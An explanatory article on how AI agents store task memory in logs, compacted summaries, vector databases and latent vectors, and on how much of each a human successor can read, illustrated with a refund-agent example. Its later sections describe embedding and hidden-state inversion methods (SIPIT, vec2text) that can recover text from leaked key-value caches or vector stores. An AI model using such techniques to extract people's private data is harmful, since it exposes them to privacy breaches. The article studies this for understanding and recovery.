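# How much of an AI agent's memory can people read? Embeddings, vector databases and self-written summaries

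## How AI agents store what they know about a task

An AI agent is a program that completes a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending an email. Agent memory is whatever the program keeps from one call to the next to continue the task. It comes in several forms: complete logs, notes and summaries that the model writes itself, searchable databases of numbers computed from text, and numbers that were never text. The form matters most when an agent stops partway through a task, because whoever has to finish it starts from the memory, and some forms are much easier for a person to use than others.

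### Why an agent needs memory outside the model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and it retains nothing between calls. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this statelessness as the basic problem that agent memory exists to solve. After a model handles a customer's complaint, for example, it has no record of the complaint at the next call unless the program sends it again. The program therefore has to assemble the model's input anew for each call.

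Most popular agents use the same loop, which *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The program sends the model everything it has accumulated: standing instructions, the user's messages, earlier replies and the results of earlier actions. The model replies with text and may also request a tool, which is a function the program can run. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the reply and the result to the record, and calls the model again. When a reply contains no tool request, the program shows it to the user and waits. One user message can lead to dozens of these rounds.

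The text an agent accumulates grows with every round, but its context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at one call, stays the same size. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. These windows are large, but agents also take on large jobs. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents. The usable limit is also lower than the official one, because a model's reasoning gets worse as its input gets longer, which engineers call context rot.

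The program therefore has to put material somewhere else and fetch the right part of it later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a cycle of writing, managing and reading, which in simplified notation comes to two lines:

action = model(input, read(memory, input), goals)

new memory = update(old memory, input, action, result)

In a well-designed system, the *update* step adds new entries and also summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes, so the memory at any moment is an edited version of events. The two lines also affect each other, because the agent acts on what it reads and then writes down the result. Du warns that one bad write can corrupt the memory for many steps.

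### A refund agent that stops after three weeks

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent handle its refund requests. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up purchases, pays refunds and writes replies. After three weeks it stops, and an employee has to take over the same morning.

The employee needs the task state, which is everything required to continue the task: facts, decisions and their reasons, promises, limits, and finished and unfinished steps. Four items serve as examples. A claim on order 4471 is still open. A customer, Mrs Dunne, was promised a call on Friday. In the first week, a manager wrote that refunds above 200 dollars need approval. The agent refused an earlier claim from a Mr Harkin because the broken lamp in his photograph was not the model the retailer had sold him.

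### The full log

The simplest method is to keep a full log of every message, reply, tool request and result, in order. Luo and colleagues define this kind of storage by the one-to-one match between its entries and what the agent did. If the refund program logged every message in full, the log contains the order number, the promise and the manager's rule. It contains the reason for refusing Mr Harkin only if the model wrote that reason down at the time.

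A agent's full history is hard for a person to read because it is so long. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. At the usual rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens, that is 600,000 words, which would take forty hours to read at 250 words a minute, though much of a real log is database output that no one would read line by line. Searching helps if the reader knows what to look for. The employee can find the order by searching for "4471", but has never heard of Mrs Dunne and so has no reason to search for her.

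The agent seldom rereads the full log either, because doing so is slow and expensive. Suppose the program in the same example made a new 100,000-token summary of that history for every question. At Claude Fable 5's prices, reading the history would cost $8 and writing the summary would cost $5. The writing alone would take about 26 minutes. With Fable 5.2, which is cheaper, the total would be $10.40, still far too much for one question. Most deployed agents therefore keep the raw history in storage but stop sending it to the model. An employee who opens the log may find facts that the agent stopped using two weeks earlier.

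### Notes and summaries the model writes itself

The model usually gets a summary in place of the log. Compaction, which is routine on long jobs, replaces an agent's long working history with something shorter. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the model generally writes the shorter version itself. The agent pauses, the program sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarize it, the summary replaces the history, and the agent resumes. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems trigger compaction well before the context window is full, to avoid context rot.

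It also repeats, and the repetition is what makes it risky. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write one turn of the loop like this:

Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

Here P is the fixed instructions and the task, Mₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, Hₜ is the history since that summary, Rₜ is the most recent exchange, and C is the model call that does the compressing. The agent then continues with only P, the new summary Mₜ and Rₜ.

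The manager's rule arrives in the first week, in H₁. The model writes the second summary from M₁ and H₂, not H₁. If M₁ left the rule out, no later summary can contain it unless someone states it again or the model guesses it. Du gives a similar case, in which an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of summary. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round and be gone by the third. This case is an illustration, not a measurement, though Du says it matches problems that people have reported with deployed systems. The 200-dollar rule could be lost in the same way, because the manager stated it once, early on, and it makes no difference until a large claim comes in.

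Summaries can help a person or model that takes over unfinished work. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction instructions from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. Someone taking over wants this information and would otherwise have to piece it together from a raw log. Some programs keep a selection of the original messages instead of summarizing, and others delete old tool results before they summarize anything. What remains after either step is still in its original words.

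Many systems also keep memory entries, short texts extracted from past interactions and saved for later sessions. An entry may record one event ("Mrs Dunne: call on Friday") or summarize many. Du imagines a returns agent that handles hundreds of requests and derives a general rule about which damaged items qualify for quick replacement. An entry like that is easy to read and correct, but it is no longer linked to the cases it came from. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, see this as the structural weakness of text memory, because a later search may return a plausible summary without the evidence needed to check it.

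### Vector databases

As notes accumulate, the program needs a way to find the right one. Searching by keyword fails when the question and the note use different words. The common solution is an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The model that computes the embedding is called the encoder. A vector database stores entries and finds them by the closeness of their embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the whole process, which for an agent's memory runs roughly as follows.

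1. The program splits the text into chunks, because an encoder cuts off anything beyond its maximum length. A crude split can fall in the middle of a thought. If one chunk ends with "no refund above 200 dollars" and the next begins "without my approval", neither chunk states the manager's rule.
2. The encoder computes a vector for every token in the light of the tokens around it, then combines these into one vector for the chunk, often by averaging.
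3. The database stores that vector under an identifier, usually with the chunk's text and some details such as its date and source.
4. When the agent needs something, the encoder turns the question into a vector as well. The database finds the closest stored vectors, and the program puts the matching texts into the model's input.

Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

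cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In a made-up example with embeddings of three numbers each, the question "What have we promised customers?" gets (1, 2, 2), which has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The note about calling Mrs Dunne gets (2, 3, 6), with length 7. The products add up to 2 + 6 + 12 = 20, and dividing by the two lengths gives a similarity of 20/21, or about 0.95. A note that order 4471 has shipped gets (6, 2, −3), also with length 7. Its products add up to 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, so its similarity is only 4/21, or about 0.19, and the database returns the note about Mrs Dunne.

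Real embeddings are much longer. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for agents built on small language models, uses embeddings of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. To save time, large databases compare the question with only a well-chosen part of the store, so they very probably return the closest entries but can miss one.

People can read most of the agent's stored knowledge without interpreting the vectors. The system uses a vector to find a note, and the model then reads the note's text, so the text has to be stored somewhere. *Your Home Remembers* (2026) describes a household assistant that saves each passage of conversation next to its embedding and gives the passage to the language model. The Rubin Observatory's assistant, described in *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026), also keeps text, source details and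 vectors together.

Some systems store vectors without their text. *EffGen* can also run on FAISS, a search library that holds only vectors and needs separate storage for the content. Chroma is a database that can hold both, but according to its documentation page *Adding Data*, developers can add embeddings alone if their documents are elsewhere, with an identifier to connect the two. If someone deletes the other store, or the employee has no access to it, the employee has only an identifier, perhaps a date, and several hundred numbers from Mrs Dunne's call. An agent's memory is therefore hard to read when the text behind a vector is gone or never existed.

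Embedding search seems especially unreliable for numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. A model scored a point when the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's. The models averaged 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. A search asking whether a 250-dollar refund is allowed may therefore miss the 200-dollar limit. The evidence is less direct for finding order 4471, because the models had to compare the sizes of numbers rather than match an exact one, but a keyword search is clearly safer. The test also measured only how cosine similarity ranks answers, so a vector could still contain the digits in a form that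 this comparison doesn't detect.

### Latent memory

Before a language model produces a word, it turns its input into many internal vectors. Latent memory is memory that an agent stores as these vectors instead of as text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) sorts the designs by where the vectors come from: a separate module generates them, the agent reuses ones left over from earlier computation, or it compresses existing ones into fewer. The best-known example of reuse is the key-value cache, which stores the vectors a model has computed for the tokens it has read so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

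Latent memory goes straight into the model's computation and, unlike an embedding in a database, need not be linked to any text. Hu and colleagues value it because it adds little delay and can preserve detail that a summary would lose. But if the refund agent had compressed its exchange with the manager into a dozen internal vectors and discarded the messages, the employee would have no text to look up. Han and colleagues place latent memory in a broader category that includes facts trained into the model's weights, and they rate that category the weakest for auditing and deletion.

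### Where the four facts might be

Working systems tend to mix these forms, so the refund agent's task state is probably scattered. The table gives a plausible arrangement.

| Fact | Where it might be | How the employee could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Order 4471 | The log, a summary's list of identifiers, a labelled field in the database | Only the vector of the note survives |
| Friday's call to Mrs Dunne | The log, a summary's list of open tasks, a memory entry | The entry leaves out the day, or no one thinks to look |
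| The 200-dollar rule | The first week's log, a memory entry, the vector database | An early summary drops it, and later ones build on that summary |
| Why Mr Harkin's claim failed | The model's reply in the log, possibly a chunk in the database | The summary keeps the refusal without the reason, or the model never wrote the reason down |

### Readable, faithful, sufficient

Three tests apply to any record the employee finds. The record is readable if a person can read it, faithful if it matches what happened, and sufficient if it contains enough information to continue the task. A record can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

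A summary written in plain English can be wrong. Min and Chen studied 667 summaries that one widely used compaction method produced while an agent worked through tasks in simulated apps with simulated users. They checked whether each entry had a source, either in what the tools had returned or in the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers had no source, compared with 67.7% of the open to-dos. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analyzed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary.

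The 67.7% is an upper bound, because the automatic judge tended to mark entries as unsupported. The user's original instructions also did not count as a source, so a to-do that merely restated the request could fail the check. Of the 29 entries behind the failures, 22 had no support, 4 did have support, and only 3 contradicted something a tool had returned. Most of these entries were the model's own interpretation of the task, written in the same style as the facts. The refund agent's equivalent would be the line "Friday: refund Mrs Dunne" when the promise was only to call her. That line looks normal, so the employee would need the log to spot the mistake. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes the general point that no one can detect such errors from the compacted text alone.

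A record can also be readable and true but leave out necessary information. Suppose a note reads only "Refused Mr Harkin's claim", and Mr Harkin then sends a new photograph. The employee can't tell whether the photograph resolves the objection, because the note doesn't include the reason for the refusal. Du uses a term from statistics to describe what memory should be, a "sufficient statistic" of the history, meaning a condensed version that works as well as the whole history for choosing the next action. The note on Mr Harkin doesn't meet that standard. How much a record must include also depends on who or what takes over. An employee can ask the manager about the refund limit, but a model may have only the text in its input.

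Latent memory fails in the opposite way, by keeping information in a form people can't read. Suppose the program saved the model's complete key-value cache on the last afternoon. Hu and colleagues note that reusing raw vectors like these loses nothing to summarizing or compression. The same model could load the file and continue with the rule, the promise and the order number all still in effect, but an employee who opened it would see only numbers.

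A record can also be sufficient without being faithful in every detail. If a summary says the manager gave the rule in the second week when it was the first, the employee will still apply it correctly. But if the summary wrongly gives the limit as 2,000 dollars, it will read just as smoothly, and the employee will approve refunds that the manager had forbidden.

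## What theory says can be recovered from stored vectors and summaries

Suppose the employee who takes over from the refund agent has only the vector for the note about Mrs Dunne's call, or only the agent's last summary. Information theory limits how much of the original text anyone could recover from either, because only a limited number of texts can have distinct records of a given size. Within that limit, how much can be recovered depends on how the model turned the text into the record.

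### Bits in a vector and bits in a text

A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so a record of k bits can take 2ᵏ different values. A vector of d numbers at b bits each holds at most d × b bits. A text of L tokens, each from a vocabulary of |V| possible tokens, takes at most L × log₂|V| bits to write down. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, combine the two into a ceiling on the number of tokens one vector can determine:

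L ≤ (d × b) / log₂|V|

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token takes just under 17 bits. In Kuratov and colleagues' example, a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens. A typical embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits holds 12,288 bits, enough for 724.

A 32-token note, about the length of the one on Mrs Dunne, takes at most 543 bits, and the embedding can hold more than twenty times that. A text of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, takes up to 135,700 bits, eleven times what the embedding can hold. At that length, there are far more possible texts than vectors, so some texts must share a vector, and no method could tell which of them the agent had stored.

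Real text takes fewer bits because it is partly predictable. A language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for the token that actually comes next, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the bits needed per character with four models. The number kept falling as the models were given more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, and it was higher for poems than for web pages.

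Their tokens averaged four to five characters. Assuming one bit per character and 4.8 characters per token, the 8,000-token text still takes 38,400 bits, three times what the embedding holds. It would fit only if each character took less than about a third of a bit. The reader would also need the same language model to decode it.

Prediction saves the least space on some of the details a successor most needs, such as order numbers. If every four-digit order number is equally likely, "4471" takes 13.3 bits to store, however good the model is. Kuratov and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained single vectors to reproduce whole texts. The limit on what a vector could reproduce depended on how unpredictable the text was, not on its length.

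The ceiling also assumes that every bit of the vector does useful work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, who compress the results of an agent's tool calls into internal vectors, write the capacity of n text tokens and of m vectors in a way that drops this assumption:

C_text(n) = n × log₂|V|

C_latent(m) = m × d_eff × log₂ B

Here d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry information, and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. Liu and colleagues call both quantities codebook capacity, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable messages. If all 768 coordinates count and B is 2¹⁶, one vector again holds 12,288 bits. If only 200 coordinates counted and B were 16, it would hold 800 bits, or 47 tokens. The formula still assumes that every combination of values can occur, and Liu and colleagues note that the usable amount depends on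 the encoder and on whatever reads the vectors. The storage bound can therefore rule out recovery, as it does for arbitrary 8,000-token texts, but it can't show that the words of a 32-token note are in the vector.

### The proof that different inputs give different internal states

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. Some of the steps lose information on their own. For example, one common step rescales vectors so that (1, 3) and (2, 6) come out practically the same. It was therefore natural to assume that hidden states lose some information about the input.

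Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the model as a whole almost never does this. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s; θ) for the last layer's vector at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. Their theorem states that, with probability one over the random starting parameters,

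s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

The proof runs as follows.

1. Take two different prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors. Every component of the model is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning one so smooth that a power series describes it around each point. So h is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
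3. One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to exclude "zero everywhere", and such a choice always exists. If the prompts differ at the last token, set the parameters so that the final vector just encodes that token and its position. If they differ earlier, make the last position copy information from the first token where they differ.
4. Training starts from random parameters, and a random draw has zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. The number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite, so this holds for all pairs of prompts at once.
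5. A training step can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, a collision still has probability zero.

The theorem covers models that read from left to right, have smooth components, draw their initial weights from a continuous random distribution, and are trained by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the guarantee doesn't cover clipping the weights or gradients, or training in low precision, both of which are common in practice.

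The proof's largest idealization is that it uses exact real numbers, while computers round, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also points out. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the storage bound. A single real number has infinitely many digits and could encode a whole library, but a vector of 768 16-bit numbers has only 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible values, too few to give every 8,000-token text a different vector.

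Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in working models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the final vectors of all 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, and compared all the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models, again without a collision. These are small samples of the possible prompts, since one-token prompts alone would give 34 billion pairs in one of the models. The tests can therefore show that collisions are rare but can't rule them out.

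Rounding matters more for stored vectors than for the model's weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded several models' weights to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead, which is closer to what happens when a program saves vectors in a compact format, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4. Longer prompts were also harder to separate because, in the hardest cases, each changed token moved the final vector less.

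### Rebuilding the input token by token

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a given state, but finding that prompt is a separate problem. Nikolaou and colleagues solve it for when someone has the model and the hidden states at every position in one layer. Their algorithm, SIPIT, relies on the left-to-right order, in which the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens.

Suppose the saved states come from the sentence "Refunds above 200 dollars need approval". SIPIT runs each candidate first token through the model and compares the result with the first saved vector. Only "Refunds" matches. It keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position until "Refunds above" reproduces the second vector, then continues to the end. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. A 32-token note with the Llama vocabulary needs at most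 4.1 million trials, whereas testing complete 32-token texts could take up to about 10¹⁶³.

SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. The gradients indicate how to change the input to reduce the mismatch. SIPIT also tolerates errors in the saved vectors if each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

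*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a variant that relies more on gradients. At each position, it adjusts an artificial input vector until the model's hidden state matches the saved one, then searches for the real token near that vector. On ten-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. With twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly at 0.65 seconds per token, while the variant's most accurate setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

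The variant's errors would mostly be harmless to a successor because they fell mainly on very common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose vectors lie close together. The variant recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably. The recovered text can also be checked without the original, by feeding it back into the model and comparing the resulting states with the saved ones. A correct reconstruction reproduced the saved states almost perfectly, while a wrong one had accumulated a mismatch about ten billion times larger by the end of a prompt.

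Given these results, a specialist with the same model might be able to turn the refund agent's saved key-value cache back into text. Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as a natural case for SIPIT. Recovery works because the program has saved so much data. At 768 numbers of 16 bits per token, the states for a 20-token sentence take up 245,760 bits, while the text itself needs at most 340. A dozen vectors that replace a long exchange don't provide one state per token, so SIPIT can't recover the text from them this way.

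### Why this does not extend to pooled embeddings

An embedding in a vector database is usually one vector for a whole chunk. If the encoder is a left-to-right model and uses its last token's state, the theorem still applies in principle, but SIPIT has no earlier states to match. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. The proof doesn't cover the many encoders that read in both directions.

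Averaging token vectors also loses information. The vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1) average to (2, 2), and so do (0, 4) and (4, 0), so someone who has only the average can't tell which pair produced it. A trained encoder may never give two texts exactly the same average, but the averages can be close enough that rounding makes them identical.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often averaging hides a large difference. For two texts, let d_μ be the distance between the averages of their token vectors and d_Σ the distance between the spreads of those vectors around the average, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their score is

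(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

and it is high when the averages nearly agree but the spreads don't. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT, an older model that nobody had tuned for search, scored 0.396 on average. An encoder built from BERT and tuned for search, GTE-base, scored 0.018. Most of the tuned encoders improved on the model they came from, though one got worse. So averaging does less damage in current encoders than the small example suggests, largely because the token vectors within one text sit close together. But a low score doesn't mean that anyone can recover the words. It also comes out low when two texts have similar averages and similar spreads, even if their words differ.

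Long and varied chunks make recovery harder. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves, for an idealized form of averaging, that the more a text's sentences differ in meaning, the further its embedding lies from the embeddings of those sentences. If one chunk contains the manager's rule, the promise to Mrs Dunne and the state of order 4471, its vector blends three unrelated subjects.

### Two histories can share one summary

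Injectivity doesn't help recover the history from a summary either. When the agent resumes after compaction, its hidden states determine the text it has just read, which is the summary. They hold no information about the history beyond what the summary contains.

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put the loss in one line. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because the summary is shorter, there can be two different histories with

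C(H₁) = C(H₂).

Suppose that the manager requires approval for refunds above 200 dollars in H₁ and above 300 in H₂, and that both histories have the summary "Large refunds need the manager's approval". Neither an employee nor any model could tell from the summary whether a 250-dollar refund needs approval. Chai and colleagues conclude that compaction can't guarantee an answer to every later question unless the program has advance information about what will matter, and they use this to argue for keeping the key-value cache. But the argument shows only that some pair of histories must have the same summary, and those two might differ only in a greeting that nobody will ever ask about.

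### Compaction as a message to someone with a question

Tirmazi and colleagues make the argument quantitative by fixing the set of possible questions. They describe compaction as a game in which an adversary chooses a history, treated as a set of items such as instructions, error messages or decisions. The compaction method shortens the history to fit a fixed budget before the question is revealed. The score depends on how good an answer the compacted record allows.

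The game has two versions. In the selection version, the method can only choose which original items to keep, as when a program drops old messages. In the generation version, it can write anything that fits the budget, as when a model writes a summary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses generation, the message-trimming tool in the developer library LangChain uses selection, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses both.

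Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the generation version is the same as one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. In that problem, one person has some data and sends a single message to another person, who uses it to answer a question the sender hasn't heard. The length of the shortest message that allows correct answers, up to a permitted error rate, is called the one-way communication complexity. The proof is short because both problems involve the same two functions, one that turns the data into a message and one that turns the message and a question into an answer. The shortest workable summary is therefore exactly as long as the shortest workable message, and decades of results about messages apply directly to summaries.

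In the refund case, the agent writes the message and the employee has the question. The minimum length holds for any reader, human or machine, because even a clever reader can't recover information the message doesn't contain. The theory covers a single compaction, which is the best case because each further round can only lose more information.

Writing can be far more compact than selecting. Suppose the retailer has 1,024 customers, each with a 10-bit number, and the memory only has to record which of them received refunds. A writing method can produce a checklist with one bit per customer, or 1,024 bits. A selecting method has to keep the numbers of refunded customers. There are exactly as many possible selections as possible refund histories, so a method that never errs has to use every selection, including the one with all 1,024 numbers, which takes 10,240 bits. For n customers, the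 gap is a factor of log₂ n. The checklist is harder to read, though, because an employee needs the customer list in the same order to interpret the ones and zeros.

### Why a summary must grow with the number of facts

Now suppose the agent has processed n claims, and each customer either did or didn't send a photograph, independently and with equal chance. Later, someone may ask about any one of the claims. There are 2ⁿ possible histories, and any two differ on at least one claim. If two histories had the same summary, an answer about that claim based only on the summary would be wrong for one of them. Every history therefore needs its own summary, and the summary needs at least n bits.

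Allowing mistakes reduces the requirement but not its growth. A standard result for this problem, which computer scientists call the index problem, is that a summary with error rate ε needs at least

n × (1 − H(ε)) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

H(ε) measures the uncertainty that remains about one fact when the answer is wrong with probability ε. For 10,000 claims and an error rate of 10%, the summary needs at least about 5,300 bits, roughly half of what perfect answers would need. If the number of claims grows to 100,000 while the summary stays at 14,000 bits, at least 28% of the answers will be wrong even with the best possible summary, compared with 50% for guessing.

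Facts that are easy to predict take fewer bits to store. If only 1% of customers sent a photograph, each claim takes 0.08 bits on average, and 10,000 claims take about 800 bits. A summary such as "no photographs except for these claims" uses this pattern to save space. But the total still rises in proportion to n.

Something similar is true of lists of names and numbers. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a coding agent that has recorded which software packages a project uses. A user later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with security flaws. Since the user might name any package, the summary has to identify the whole set, which takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits for N items out of U possible ones. If the refund agent has paid out on 1,000 orders from a million possible order numbers, the minimum is about 10,000 bits. A plain list of the numbers takes 20,000, so a perfect record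 must be at least about half as long as the list.

### A test on 15,000 web addresses

An approximate record can be much shorter, and computer scientists know nearly the best way to make one. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the item into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item later, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the program never recorded the item. If all are 1, it probably did, though other items may have set the same bits. The filter thus never misses a recorded item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. For N items and a false-alarm rate of ε, it needs about

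1.44 × N × log₂(1/ε) bits,

which is within 44% of the theoretical minimum for a filter that never misses. For 15,000 items and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is about 143,500 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

Tirmazi and colleagues compared Anthropic's compaction service for developers with this standard, using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the model's context. They told the service that they would later ask only whether a given address was on the list, and that it could use any representation it liked. After compaction, they asked about 100 addresses from the list and 100 others, each in a separate request with only the summary. They ran the whole test three times.

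The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. In the first run the model answered "no" to nearly everything and missed 97% of the listed addresses, while in the third it answered "yes" for almost half of the unlisted ones. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or some 1,800 characters. They contained general descriptions of the list, such as fake PayPal pages, well-known sites and many pages about Montreal, and an explicit note that they couldn't preserve it. A Bloom filter of the same size has less than one bit per address and wrongly reports about 63% of unlisted addresses as listed. But it recognizes every listed address, so its overall error rate is lower, at about a third.

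As a control, Tirmazi and colleagues asked the same questions with all 15,000 addresses still in the context. The error rate fell to 2%. The model could answer when it had the list, so the compaction had destroyed the information.

The summaries failed partly because of their form and length. A Bloom filter did better with the same number of bits, and a longer summary could have kept some of the addresses. The test covers one service, one model and one unusual kind of question, and Tirmazi and colleagues warn against generalizing from it. An agent's summary may well keep a manager's rule even if it loses a list of 15,000 addresses. The refund agent faces a comparable risk when asked a question such as "Have we already paid this order?" about any of several thousand orders. A summary that describes the typical order very well might be no help in answering it.

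### From what is possible to what a successor can do

A record that is good in theory may be impossible to produce or read in practice. The communication result shows that a short enough message exists, but not that a language model can write it or answer from it. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a model could carry out the steps for checking a Bloom filter placed in its context. An employee could check the filter with a small program if the agent had left both the filter and a note of the hash functions.

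*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) separates two meanings of "invertible". In the weaker sense, practically every model is invertible on any finite collection of texts, because each text gets its own vector. The stricter sense requires that someone can find a method for turning vectors back into text with a reasonable amount of computing, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on one high-end processor. By that standard, models trained to predict the next token or to search did badly. A decoder trained on their single-vector embeddings got only about 5% of the tokens right, hardly more than with an untrained model. Models trained to reproduce their input did far better. The 5% result comes from one method and computing budget, and a better decoder might recover more, so it doesn't prove that the rest of the information is gone.

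Checking a guess is much easier than reading a vector. If the employee suspects that the lost note was "Call Mrs Dunne on Friday", a program can run that sentence through the same encoder and compare the result with the stored vector. An exact match would be strong evidence, and a near match weaker evidence, because "Call Mrs Dunne on Thursday" probably has a similar vector. As with a search of the log, the employee has to know what to look for.

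The lower limits on summary length can also overstate what an ordinary handover needs. They are strictest when the summary must answer every possible question. Tirmazi and colleagues also analyze questions drawn from a known distribution, for which the required length can be much smaller. Most successors will ask about open orders, promises and limits. The refund agent's four facts fit into a short paragraph, and no theorem prevents a summary from containing them all.

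However, the agent doesn't know the distribution when it writes the summary. The equivalence with one-way communication also holds only if the question doesn't depend on the summary, but an employee reads the summary first and then asks about whatever it leaves unclear. Questions chosen this way can only make the task harder. On the other hand, the theory assumes that the employee has only the summary, while a real employee may find the reason for refusing Mr Harkin in the log.

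## Experiments that reconstruct text from embeddings

An employee who finds a stored vector but no text can try to reconstruct the words from the numbers. Researchers call this embedding inversion, and most of them study it as a privacy risk, in which a thief copies and reads a vector database whose owner thought it was unreadable. A legitimate successor, such as this employee, has the same technical problem but also some advantages, such as the company's account with the encoder's provider and other notes whose text has survived. The successor also needs more detail, because a thief learns something private just by finding out that the retailer promised some customer a call, while the employee has to know that the customer is Mrs Dunne and the day is Friday.

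### How vec2text works

Let e be the stored vector and φ the encoder. The aim is to find the text x with the highest value of

cos(φ(x), e).

There are far too many possible texts to try every one. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) made the search manageable with a method they named vec2text.

1. A language model, the inverter, turns the stored vector into a first guess. It has learned to do this from millions of texts paired with their embeddings.
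2. The program sends the guess to the encoder and gets back the guess's own vector, ê.
3. A second language model, the corrector, takes in the stored vector e, the guess's vector ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess. From these it writes a new version.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a set number of rounds. Some versions stop earlier, once a new guess is no closer to e than the last one.

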